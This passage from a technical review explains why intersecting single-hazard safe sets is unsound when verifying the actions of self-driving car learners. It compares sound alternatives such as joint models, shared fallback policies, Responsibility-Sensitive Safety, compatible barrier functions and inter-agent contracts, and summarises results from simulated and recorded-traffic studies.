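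The two sides are equal exactly when the intersection is itself a controlled invariant set. A common action in the current state is not enough. The car approaching the lane had four common actions, and three of them led to a state from which a collision was unavoidable. *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (2024) gives a similar condition for controllers that stabilise a system. If, at every state and time in question, some value of the shared control is acceptable for every part of the system, the parts' separate solutions combine into an exact solution for the whole.

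The containment result assumes that each hazard moves the same way in the single-hazard and joint models. The car that gives way to a pedestrian violates this assumption, which is why the intersection could block a safe turn. When the assumption holds, any state the intersection rejects is unsafe, but a state it accepts may still be unsafe.

### Barrier functions with no common input

Control engineers meet the same conflict when they combine barrier functions. With one barrier function h, the controller may use any input that keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where the positive number α determines how fast h may fall. With several barrier functions, it needs an input that satisfies all these inequalities at once. Molnar and Ames (2023) point out in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* that each inequality may have a solution even when no input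 satisfies them all.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s. A slower car is 12 m ahead, moving at 5 m/s, and a faster one is 9 m behind, moving at 15 m/s. One barrier function is the gap ahead minus the distance the middle car covers in a second, or 12 − 10 = 2 m. The other is the gap behind minus the distance the rear car gains in a second, or 9 − 5 = 4 m. Both are positive, so the state lies in both single-hazard safe sets.

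If the other two cars hold their speed and the middle car accelerates at u, the first function changes at a rate of −5 − u and the second at a rate of −5 + u. With α = 1, the inequalities are

- −5 − u ≥ −2, so u ≤ −3;
- −5 + u ≥ −4, so u ≥ 1.

The car would have to brake at 3 m/s² or more for the car ahead and accelerate at 1 m/s² or more for the car behind.

Molnar and Ames prove an exact test for such conflicts when inputs are unlimited. Each inequality can be written as cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where u is the input. A common input exists if and only if every set of non-negative weights that makes the weighted sum of the dᵢ zero also makes the weighted sum of the cᵢ at least zero. In the example, the inequalities become −3 − u ≥ 0 and −1 + u ≥ 0. Adding them with weights of 1 cancels u and leaves −4 on the left, so at least one left side is negative whatever the car does. *Compatibility of Multiple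 Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls constraints "compatible" if one input can satisfy them all.

Sometimes the designer can remove the conflict by changing α. With α = 2, the limits become u ≤ −1 and u ≥ −3, and braking at 2 m/s² satisfies both. But if the gaps are 10 m ahead and 5 m behind, both barrier functions are zero and α has no effect. The car would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more and also accelerate at 5 m/s² or more. This state is on the edge of both single-hazard sets and still belongs to both, but no input keeps the car in both. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive a test for whether a conflict in a linear system can be removed by tuning or requires a new design.

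When every barrier function limits the same input, as in a car that can only speed up or slow down, it is simple to check whether one value of the input satisfies them all. Each inequality sets a lower or an upper bound on the input, and the limits of the brakes and engine add further bounds. A common input exists if the highest lower bound is no greater than the lowest upper bound. In one example by Mousavi and colleagues, an object moving along a line can accelerate at up to 2 units, but in one of the states that the design was supposed to keep safe, a single barrier function requires an acceleration of at least 2.6.

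Having more inputs can help. Mousavi and colleagues show that a common input always exists if the barrier functions act on the inputs in independent directions and the inputs are unlimited. Real inputs have limits, and two demands that are each within those limits may exceed them together. For its guarantee, *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) therefore also requires that the barrier functions not interfere with one another, in a sense the paper defines, and that each be satisfiable on its own with inputs from the same prescribed set.

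### Leaking corners

Researchers in reachability analysis call this mistake the leaking corner problem. They compute the states from which a system cannot avoid an unsafe region, and they often save computation by splitting the system into smaller ones and combining the results. Mitchell (2011), in *Scalable Calculation of Reach Sets and Tubes for Nonlinear Systems*, warned that choosing the control separately for each part could produce "leaky corners". These are states where avoiding danger in one dimension requires a different control from avoiding it in another. The combined calculation counts such a state as safe because each danger is avoidable on its own.

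In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) worked out when splitting gives the exact answer. In one example, a car moving at constant speed has to avoid a square obstacle by steering. They solved the problem separately for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a grid with 251 points per dimension, the full calculation took about 80 minutes and the split calculation about 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable.

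Splitting works for the square because the car hits it only if both coordinates are inside it at the same moment. The car can therefore avoid it by carrying out just one of the two plans, which keeps one coordinate outside. With two separate hazards, it has to carry out both plans. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined answer is still exact if the plans use separate controls. They explain that it may not be exact if the plans share a control, because the plans may set it to different values. In the left turn, both plans depend on the car's acceleration, which is its only control.

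He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, measured how common these errors can be. Their calculation gives a state a positive value if the system can stay out of the unsafe region from there, and a zero or negative value if it cannot. For two hazards, the split calculation finds a value for each hazard separately and takes the lower one, which is again the minimum rule. They define a leaking corner as any state where the split and full calculations give different values.

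One test used a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and two controls, thrust and torque. The unsafe region was everything beyond a wall on one side or below a floor. The grid had 21 points per variable, or about 86 million points. After one time step of 0.02 seconds, the split calculation gave the wrong value at 3.89 million points, about 4.5% of the grid, with a largest error of 0.04. Most of these errors may not matter for safety, since an error changes whether a state is classed as safe only if it moves the value across zero.

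Errors can spread as the calculation looks further ahead. In a simpler test, the mirror image of avoiding two hazards, a point moving in a plane had to reach a region where both coordinates were in range. On a grid of 10,201 points, the number of wrong values rose from 200 after one step to 1,344 after ten. Each coordinate had its own control, but the point's total speed was limited, so moving at full speed along one coordinate left no speed for the other. A car that brakes for one hazard and steers around another has a similar problem, because braking and steering use the same tyre grip.

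He and colleagues look for leaking corners where the separate values for the two hazards are close together, because a system facing two about equally urgent hazards may not have time for two manoeuvres. If one hazard is much more urgent, the system can deal with it first and still have room to avoid the other.

### Why adding up the risks does not help

The union bound is a rule of probability which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. It seems to justify using the intersection of the safe sets and allowing for a little more risk. If an action's risk is at most 0.0001 for each of two hazards, the total risk would seem to be at most 0.0002.

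But the separate risks must all refer to the same policy. The minimum rule calculates the risk from hazard 1 under one policy and from hazard 2 under another. In the three-state example, both risks are zero and so is their sum, although entering makes a collision certain. Under the policy of always going left, the risks are 0 and 1, and the union bound correctly gives 1.

Multiplying the two safety probabilities, as if the hazards were independent, fails for the same reason. A stricter threshold does not help either, because each single-hazard probability in the example is exactly 1. If two single-hazard probabilities are both 0.9999 and the hazards do not influence each other, the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.9999.

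The union bound works when the verifier evaluates one continuation against every hazard. Suppose that after some action, braking to a standstill carries a collision risk of 0.00003 from the other car and 0.00005 from the pedestrian. The total risk of taking the action and then braking is at most 0.00008, so the action meets the safety threshold of 0.9999. The continuation need not be the best one for either hazard, but a poor choice will make the verifier reject actions that would be safe with a better one.

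Even then, the designer has to divide the permitted risk among the hazards. If the limit on total risk is 0.0001 and each of 20 hazards is allowed that much, the bound on the total is 0.002. To keep the bound within the limit, the average risk per hazard can be at most 0.000005.

If the hazards influence one another, the verifier must also calculate each risk with the other hazards present. A car that brakes for a pedestrian may endanger the vehicle behind it more than a model without pedestrians predicts, and adding up the risks does not correct that error. The bound also applies only if the agent follows the chosen continuation, since a learner's small risks can still add up over a run.

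## Ways to combine safe sets soundly

Intersecting single-hazard safe sets is unsound because each set can rely on a different future course of action. A sound method must ensure that a single course of action keeps the system safe from all the hazards. Methods differ in how much computation they need and how many safe actions they block.

### Solving the joint problem

The most direct method is to model all the hazards together and compute a single safety probability for each action. Each policy is evaluated against all the hazards at once, so an action gets a low score if it leads to a state where they can't all be avoided. The calculation also accounts for interactions between hazards, such as the gap that opens when another car gives way to a pedestrian. If the model is correct, no sound method can certify more actions at the same threshold.

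The drawback is that every additional road user multiplies the number of states. The table uses the grid from the left-turn study and assumes that each state needs four probabilities, one per acceleration, at four bytes each.

| Other road users | States | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 204 × 145 = 29,580 | 0.5 MB |
| One car | 204 × 793 = 161,772 | 2.6 MB |
| One car, one pedestrian | 204 × 793 × 145 ≈ 23 million | 375 MB |
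| Two cars, one pedestrian | 23 million × 793 ≈ 19 billion | 298 GB |
| Two cars, two pedestrians | 19 billion × 145 ≈ 2.7 trillion | 43 TB |

Bouton and colleagues solved the model with 23 million states in their follow-up paper. A large server could store the table for a second car, but value iteration would have to update every entry many times. Treating two identical cars as interchangeable could halve the work, but that saving is small next to the factor of 793. The grid is also coarse, with position steps of 2 m and, for vehicles, speed steps of 2 m/s. Halving both step sizes would multiply the 23 million states by about 64.

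### One fallback policy for every hazard

Choosing one fallback policy π in advance and checking it against each hazard separately takes much less computation. Suppose π picks its action from the current state alone, and let Cᵢ be the set of states from which π is certain to avoid hazard i forever.

C₁ and C₂ are the sets of states from which the policy π avoids hazard 1 and hazard 2, respectively. Because both sets describe the same policy, π avoids both hazards from exactly the states in C₁ ∩ C₂.

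The intersection is also a controlled invariant set. Suppose the car is in C₁ ∩ C₂ and takes the action π prescribes. From any state that can follow, π must still avoid both hazards, since otherwise it would not have been certain to avoid them from the start. So the next state is in C₁ ∩ C₂ too. Both verifiers certify the fallback action, so the two safe action sets always share at least one action. The learner may also take any other action that is certain to keep the car in C₁ ∩ C₂.

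This solves the problem of the car approaching a lane with a pedestrian crossing just beyond it, where the intersection of the single-hazard sets allowed all four accelerations. If the shared fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², the car can still stop 0.9 m short of the lane. After half a second of any other acceleration, it could no longer stop before the lane, so the verifier certifies only braking at 4 m/s².

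In the left-turn study, the change to the program would be small. Bouton and colleagues calculate the value of each action by assuming the best possible action at the next step. With a shared fallback, the calculation uses the fallback's action instead:

Pᵢ(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The tables stay as small as before, and the work grows in proportion to the number of hazards. If the fallback ends in a standstill, the safety formula also must not require the car to reach its goal.

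When the fallback carries some risk, the union bound applies because all the probabilities refer to the same policy. If π avoids each of two hazards with a probability of at least 0.9999, it avoids both with a probability of at least 0.9998. For independent hazards, the exact figure would be 0.99980001, so the bound loses very little here. With ten hazards, the bound is 0.999. The other problems with probability thresholds remain. Small risks add up over a run, and the safe action set can become empty, in which case the car should carry on with the fallback.

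A shared fallback has two requirements. First, the model of each hazard must stay valid when the other hazards are present. A model of the other car that leaves out pedestrians is no longer valid when that car brakes for one. The designer can fix this by letting the modelled car brake at any moment, which makes the verifier more cautious. Second, the fallback must use only information that every single-hazard model contains, such as the self-driving car's own position and speed. If it depended on the pedestrian's position, the check against the other car would need the pedestrian in its model too.

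The method also blocks any action that the fallback cannot recover from, even if another policy could. Suppose the fallback is always to brake, and the verifier does not assume that other drivers will stop for a stationary car. The self-driving car could then never enter a lane that traffic might use. A better fallback would brake if the car can stop short of the lane, and otherwise accelerate until it has cleared the lane. This is still a single policy, because it specifies one action for every position and speed.

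A designer can also prepare several fallbacks and certify an action if at least one of them is safe against every hazard after that action. The verifier has to test each fallback against all the hazards before moving on to the next. If it instead looked for a working fallback for each hazard in turn, it could approve a different one each time and repeat the original mistake.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

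Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies much the same idea to road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It came from Mobileye, then a division of Intel. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model's aim as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving.

No car can rule out every accident, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from driving into it. A driver who allowed for the worst that everybody else might do could not drive at all. The model is therefore meant to express the legal duty of care in mathematics, so that a car can be shown to have behaved responsibly.

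*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each rule as a condition on the state and a "proper response". The response works like a fallback policy, and the condition describes states from which it is safe. For a car following another, the condition is that the gap is at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car may take a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then has to brake at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. If both cars travel at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 14.1 m. If the gap is any smaller, the rear car has to make the proper response.

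The responses to different cars do not conflict, so one action can satisfy them all. For example, the middle car of three in a row must brake at 4 m/s² or more to respond to the car ahead, but no harder than 8 m/s² to protect the car behind. Any braking between 4 and 8 m/s² meets both requirements. If more cars ahead are too close, they also require braking of at least 4 m/s², so the same action still works. Similarly, a car that is too close to a neighbour at its side must stop drifting towards it, and a car that has stopped moving sideways satisfies this requirement for the neighbours on both sides.

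The barrier functions in the earlier example of three cars required the middle car to brake and accelerate at the same time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this conflict by making the rear driver responsible for the gap behind the middle car. The pairwise checks are then sound, provided that the other drivers meet their own responsibilities and the tyres have enough grip to brake and straighten up at the same time.

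The main criticism is that the guarantee for a single car covers only blame. If everyone follows the rules, there are no accidents, but the proof for a single car assumes that the others act responsibly. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that somebody on the road always drives recklessly, and states the result as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident. A tailgater can still hit a car that follows the policy. Defenders reply, fairly, that no rule could prevent this without keeping cars off the road, but passengers care about being hit as well as about who is at fault.

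The model assigns blame based on the moment when the situation became dangerous. The same paper points out that, once delays are taken into account, two cars can place that moment at different times, and it is not obvious that every accident has one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that its underlying principles are informal, so someone has to turn them into precise conditions for each driving scenario. A car in a scenario without a rule has no guarantee. *Algorithmic Ethics* objects that the rules are written as equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, which makes it impossible to derive their logical consequences.

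### Barrier functions that work together

For barrier functions, the equivalent of a shared fallback policy is a shared controller. Schneeberger, Dörfler and Mastellone (2023), in *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, prove that if one controller keeps the system inside the safe set of every barrier function, it also keeps the system inside their intersection. Their program searches for the controller and the barrier functions together, and proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It alternates between two optimisation problems to make the safe set as large as possible. The method only works if the equations of motion are polynomial, and the search may fail even if a solution exists.

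Designing each barrier function separately is easier than designing them together. In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou do this by assuming weaker controls than the system has, which leaves some control in reserve for combining the responses.

In one of their examples, an object moves on a plane towards the corner where two walls meet. It can accelerate at up to 1 unit forwards or backwards and, at the same time, up to 1 unit left or right. Suppose it heads straight for the corner at a speed of 1, and the walls meet at an angle of about 106 degrees. According to the barrier function for either wall alone, the object can wait until it is 0.29 units from the corner before accelerating away. But at that point, avoiding one wall requires full acceleration backwards and to the right, while avoiding the other requires full acceleration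 backwards and to the left, and the object can't do both. It could have avoided both walls by braking in a straight line at 1 unit from 0.5 units away.

Breeden and Panagou instead design each function as if the accelerations in the two directions could add up to no more than about 0.83. The object then must start slowing down 0.60 units from the corner, where braking in a straight line at 0.83 satisfies both functions. The extra tenth of a unit comes from designing the functions separately.

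They prove that this works if the barrier functions do not interfere, which here means that the walls meet at a right angle or wider. In a narrower corner, moving away from one wall means moving towards the other, so the guarantee no longer applies. They solve this by adding another barrier function, such as an imaginary wall across the corner, which makes the object slow down earlier. An algorithm automates this by finding states on the edges of two safe sets where no input satisfies both functions, adding a function that excludes them, and repeating. If the algorithm finishes with a non-empty set, that set is controlled invariant, though generally smaller than the largest possible one. The algorithm may also end with an empty set.

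*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) shows that some designs need no such repairs. It covers systems with as many inputs as controlled quantities, where the inputs can steer each quantity independently and each quantity has an upper and a lower limit. The two limits act in opposite directions, but both can always be met because the upper limit is above the lower one. The paper also gives a formula for the safe input, so the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. In a simulation, a drone used thrust and torque to keep its height and tilt within limits. The guarantee requires the tilt to stay below 90 degrees, since a drone on its side cannot use thrust to control its height. It also doesn't account for limits on thrust and torque. The result does not apply to the car in the left turn, because the car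 has several hazards to avoid and only one input.

Another approach is to merge all the barrier functions into one. Molnar and Ames use the formula

h = −(1/κ) · ln(Σ exp(−κhᵢ)),

which is a smooth version of the minimum. The number κ determines how closely h follows the lowest of the N functions, and h is never more than ln(N)/κ below it. With two functions and κ = 10, the difference is at most 0.07. Since h is never above the minimum, the merged safe set lies inside the intersection. A similar formula approximates the maximum, so a designer can combine conditions with "or" as well as "and". For example, a robot avoids a box if it is to the left of it, to the right, above or below.

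The merged function h is not automatically a valid barrier function, as Molnar and Ames acknowledge. In the example of three cars in a row, gaps of 13 m ahead and 8 m behind make both barrier functions equal 3. Accelerating lowers one function and raises the other at the same rate, so the two effects on h cancel. h therefore falls at 5 m/s whatever the middle car does, but the barrier condition with α = 1 allows at most about 2.9 m/s. The designer still has to check that an acceptable input exists everywhere in the merged set.

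*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) combines safe sets by union. Each set contains the states from which one backup controller works. If the system starts in any of the sets, that set's controller can keep it there, so the union is controlled invariant. A designer can prepare several fallbacks for the left turn for the same reason.

Switching between the sets might make a controller change its commands abruptly, so Ong and colleagues add a variable that relaxes the conditions from sets the system is not in. Where sets overlap, one input must still satisfy the conditions of all of them. In a simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within a certain angle of a fixed direction while following a path around the edge of the permitted region. It could follow the edge safely with five backup controllers, each steering towards a different orientation, but could not reach the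 edge with only one. The proof assumes that checking the backup routes at a finite number of points is enough.

### Small groups and learned corrections

In their follow-up paper, Bouton and colleagues compromise between the joint model and separate models by solving small groups of road users jointly and then applying the minimum rule. Their groups keep the most important interaction, between the other car and the pedestrian, and the self-driving car needs only one large table for all the groups. Their program was too slow to make a decision every 0.1 seconds with more than seven cars and one pedestrian, though they suggest running the calculations in parallel or deciding less often.

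Larger groups would catch more conflicts, such as those between two cars, but no fixed size is enough. Suppose a room has four exits and four hazards, each of which blocks a different exit. Any group of three hazards leaves an exit open, so checking each group separately gives entering the room a safety probability of 1. With all four present, a collision is certain. Adding one more exit and one more hazard makes groups of four fail in the same way, and the example can be extended to any group size.

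Safe sets for groups of hazards can be combined soundly if they share a fallback policy, because the verifier can calculate that policy's risk in each group and add up the results. Every hazard has to appear in at least one group, and each group's model has to stay valid when road users outside the group are present. The second condition is easier to meet with groups than with single hazards, because a group can contain both the other car and the pedestrian it gives way to.

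Another option is to keep the approximate scores and train a neural network to correct them. Bouton (2018), in *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, takes this idea from engineering design, where a cheap simulation plus a learned correction can stand in for an expensive one. The estimated return of an action becomes

Q(s, a) ≈ Q₀(s, a) + δ(s, a),

where Q₀ combines the solutions for the small groups and δ is the network's correction. The correction is close to zero in most states, which makes it easier to learn than the whole function. In a simulated crosswalk where obstacles could hide pedestrians, it reduced collisions and made the car's trajectories more efficient. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the method for problems with many agents or objects in general.

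A learned correction does not guarantee safety, which Bouton lists as an open problem. It is least reliable where it matters most, when an action scores 1 for each hazard separately but leads to a certain collision. The correction must then be −1, but a network that has rarely or never seen such a case during training has little or no data from which to learn this. The correction is more useful for estimating rewards within a safe set that another method has certified. A mistake then wastes time, but it cannot make the shield allow an uncertified action.

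### Contracts between agents

When the other road users also run shields, they can help to solve the problem, because each agent's shield can guarantee something that the others rely on. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and have long used it to verify large programs one part at a time.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling apply compositional shielding to a line of ten cars. The front car moves freely, and each of the others has to stay more than 0 and less than 200 m behind the car ahead. A joint model would need 19 variables for the ten speeds and nine distances. A shield for one car needs only three: its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. If each variable took 20 values, the joint model would have about 5 × 10²⁴ states, compared with 8,000 for the one-car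 model.

Simply giving each car its own shield fails for every car that has another behind it. When two cars collide in this model, both stop and no longer respond. A car hit from behind therefore cannot avoid the car ahead, which might reverse into it. No shield can prevent this, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it.

The solution is to build the shields in order, starting with the last car. Its shield guarantees that it will never hit the car ahead. The next car's shield can then be built on the assumption that nothing will hit that car from behind, and it guarantees the same for the car in front. Repeating this step up to the front of the line covers every car. The shields don't need to communicate while the cars are driving. In the paper's two case studies, this method cut the time to compute the shields from hours to seconds.

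The agents can also learn one after another if each depends only on those before it. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no agent can do better without another doing worse, but the total reward may not be the highest possible. The main limitation is that a person has to supply the guarantees, and these must not be circular. If car A's shield assumes that car B is safe and car B's shield assumes that car A is safe, neither car has been proved safe.

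*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such circles by checking all the promises together. A contract has one promise per agent, and the promises together must imply that the whole system is safe. The verifier accepts the contract only if the agents' shields can keep every promise at the same time.

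They explain the benefit with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe combination is both choosing 1. This could represent two self-driving cars at a narrow junction, with 0 for waiting and 1 for going. If each car may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both have to wait forever. If a contract commits the second car to waiting, the first can go. A central controller could allow three of the four combinations, while separate shields can allow at most two, and the contract determines which two.

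Before training, the verifier certifies a collection of contracts. During training, another learning algorithm tries them and favours those that earn the team more reward. Every contract in the collection is safe, so trying a bad one lowers the team's reward but does not compromise safety. Adalat and colleagues prove that the method can find the best safe policy if the collection contains a contract that allows it. The agents can act without central control, but certification still uses a model of the whole system, so it remains difficult when there are many states.

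Contracts suit fleets of vehicles or warehouse robots better than they suit the left turn. A pedestrian does not run a shield, so a contract's terms for the pedestrian are only assumptions about how people walk. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same weakness, since it is in effect a contract that other drivers never agreed to.

### Comparing the methods

In this table, a method is sound if, after any action it certifies, the learner can still meet the safety requirement for all the hazards together.

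| Method | Soundness | Permissiveness | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting single-hazard safe sets | Unsound | Allows some traps and blocks some safe gaps | One small table for each type of hazard |
| Joint model | Sound if the model is right | The highest of any sound method | Multiplies with every road user |
| Shared fallback policy | Sound if each hazard's model holds with the others present | Limited to what the fallback can handle; more fallbacks help | Proportional to hazards × fallbacks |
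| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Sound if other road users follow the rules | Depends on the assumed response times and braking | One formula per road user |
| Barrier functions designed for weaker controls | Sound if they do not interfere, or after successful repair | Makes the system slow down earlier | Low while running; repairs can be expensive |
| Merged barrier function | Sound only after a further check | Slightly less than the intersection | One formula per step, plus the check |
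| Lowest score over small groups | Unsound | Keeps interactions within each group | One large table, consulted once per group |
| Learned correction | No guarantee | Depends on training | Training a network |
| Contracts between agents | Sound if every agent runs its shield | Depends on the contract | One small shield per agent, but a joint model for circular contracts |

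## Driving simulations with restricted actions

Intersecting single-hazard safe sets is unsound, but Bouton and colleagues used this method for a simulated left turn and had no collisions. Simulations can measure how often a theoretical flaw causes problems if they include enough runs and the right kind of traffic.

### Results for the left turn

Bouton and colleagues compared four drivers over 10,000 runs in each of three scenarios. The restricted learner chose among certified actions. A second driver picked certified actions at random, which tested the verifier on its own. The unrestricted learner could take any action and lost points for collisions. The rule-based driver followed handwritten rules similar to those controlling the other car. The table gives the share of runs with a collision and the average number of time steps to reach the goal.

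| Driver | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted learner | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |
| Random certified actions | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Rule-based driver | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |

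With both hazards present, the unrestricted learner collided in 96 runs and the rule-based driver in 362. The restricted learner avoided all collisions but took 28% more steps than the unrestricted one.

When a pedestrian was the only hazard, the restricted learner was safer and 24% quicker. The unrestricted learner had to work out from occasional penalties when it could safely pass a pedestrian, while the restricted learner had that information from the start and only had to learn to arrive sooner. This probably explains the difference.

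Bouton and colleagues trained the unrestricted learner with collision penalties from 1 to 5 and penalties of up to 0.05 per action, but no setting matched the restricted learner's combination of safety and speed. The rule-based driver was easier to beat because it crashed in about one in 28 turns when both hazards were present. For their follow-up paper, they wrote a more cautious rule-based driver that has no collisions when it can see everyone perfectly.

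### What zero collisions can show

The 10,000 runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.03%, which is three times the specified limit of 0.01%. If each run ends in a collision with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, 37% of experiments of this size would have no collisions. Confirming the limit with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

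The result rules out much higher rates, such as the 22 collisions in 10,000 runs that the threshold could allow with one other car. The random driver took more than three times as many steps as the restricted learner and also had no collisions. Most certified actions must therefore have added almost no risk in this traffic.

The restricted learner and the random driver together completed 60,000 runs without a collision, so their average collision rate across all scenarios is below about 0.005%. The rate could be higher in the hardest scenario, and for the restricted learner facing both hazards the upper bound is 0.03%.

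More runs would not make up for an inaccurate model, because the simulated car and pedestrian behaved as the verifier assumed. The self-driving car also always had access to their routes. The experiment tested the grid, the intersection of the safe sets and the braking fallback, but not whether real people behave like the model. Traffic entered the scene at no more than 8 m/s, whereas the second car in the earlier example of a trap between a lane and a pedestrian crossing approached at 15 m/s.

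The study also doesn't show how much intersecting the safe sets slows the learner, because none of its drivers used a joint safe set. The restricted learner took 6.3 steps longer than the unrestricted one with both hazards, and 7.6 steps longer with only a car, where there was nothing to intersect. This gives no sign that the intersection caused a large delay, but the unrestricted learner is a poor baseline because it gained some of its speed by taking risks. To measure the delay, researchers would have to run the same learner in the same traffic with each type of safe set.

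### Noise, hidden road users and busier traffic

In their follow-up paper, Bouton and colleagues used a joint model of one car and one pedestrian, and took the lowest score over such groups in busier scenes. They tested it in five scenarios:

- one car, with noisy sensors;
- one car that starts out hidden behind an obstacle, also with noisy sensors;
- one car and one pedestrian, with perfect sensors;
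- one car that turns left and gives way if the self-driving car has already set off, with perfect sensors;
- a stream of cars and pedestrians, with noisy sensors and obstacles.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 m for positions and 0.5 m/s for speeds. The sensors also missed road users 10% of the time and sometimes detected one that was not there.

Over 10,000 simulations, neither the restricted learner nor a rule-based driver whose unsafe choices the verifier replaced had a collision. This suggests that the safety came from the verifier rather than from training. Training mattered more for speed, but only in the fifth and busiest scenario, where the learners were about twice as fast as the rule-based drivers and the restricted learner was about as fast as the unrestricted one. In the first four scenarios, all the drivers took about the same time.

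The verifier's guarantees don't cover the scenarios with noise, because its probabilities are calculated as if the car's observations were perfect. To deal with noise, Bouton and colleagues trained five neural networks to estimate where the other road users were, including any behind obstacles. The car then weighted the score of each action by how likely each estimated situation was. This method assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, which can make an action look better than it is. They also trained the networks on 3,000 trajectories generated by the same simulator, so the networks might do worse with a real camera, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

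Crowded scenes remained a problem because using the lowest score may be too cautious there and the program was too slow to handle more than about seven cars. Bouton and colleagues consider up to 0.5 seconds between decisions reasonable, but a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m in that time.

### Recorded traffic on German roads

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Munich published three studies that used recordings of real traffic. In each recorded scene, they replaced one vehicle with the learner, which had to reach the spot where that vehicle had ended up. Their verifiers computed every area that the other vehicles could reach within physical limits and traffic rules. They certified only plans that stayed clear of these areas, and did not use a probability threshold.

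**Changing lanes.** In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) used recordings from six places on German motorways. The learner could change lanes left or right, or stay in its lane. For each option, the verifier planned a path of up to 2.7 seconds, added full braking at the end and checked whether the car would stay out of any area another vehicle could occupy. If no option passed, the car switched to an adaptive cruise control that the group had proved safe for an unlimited time.

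The restricted learners caused no collisions in training or testing. Without the restriction, the two types of network caused collisions in 0.8% and 1.3% of the test scenarios. But the restriction lowered the share of goals reached, from 95.0% to 87.5% for a network with memory and from 97.1% to 75.4% for one without. Krasowski and colleagues call the restricted learners' success comparable to that of the unrestricted ones, which overstates the result for the network without memory. Average speeds were almost the same as those of the human drivers, so the restricted cars were not simply driving slowly.

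The checks increased the time per training step from 0.112 to 5.46 seconds. Although the restricted learners needed only a third as many steps, their training took about 16 times as long overall.

**City junctions.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) restricts the car's actions in simulations of three junctions in Aachen. An invariably safe braking set contains the positions and speeds from which the car can keep a safe distance by braking, even if the vehicle ahead brakes. The verifier used these sets to check lane keeping and lane changes. A separate check kept the car out of any part of the junction that another vehicle might occupy at the same time.

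Each plan consists of an action followed by one of two fail-safe manoeuvres. The car either brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill, or accelerates until it has left the junction and then brakes. The verifier certifies an action only if at least one of its two plans passes both checks. This resembles intersecting the safe sets in the left-turn study, but it is sound here because both checks apply to the same complete plan. If no new action passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre attached to its previous action.

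The researchers also trained learners with only one of the two checks. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each learner reached its goal, followed by the share in which it caused a collision.

| Checks used | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.9%, 4.1% | 44.4%, 7.2% | 75.0%, 1.4% |
| Lane check | 75.8%, 1.9% | 54.6%, 4.6% | 71.2%, 2.4% |
| Junction check | 43.3%, 4.5% | 30.4%, 4.9% | 51.7%, 2.4% |
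| Both | 29.9%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.0% | 28.8%, 0.0% |

The lane check alone helped the learner reach more goals at two of the three junctions, because the learner had fewer bad actions to try. Only both checks together prevented all collisions that the car would have caused, but the car then reached fewer than a third of its goals. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the low goal rate mainly to the verifier's lack of right-of-way rules. The verifier did not account for other drivers giving way, so the car waited until the junction was certain to be clear.

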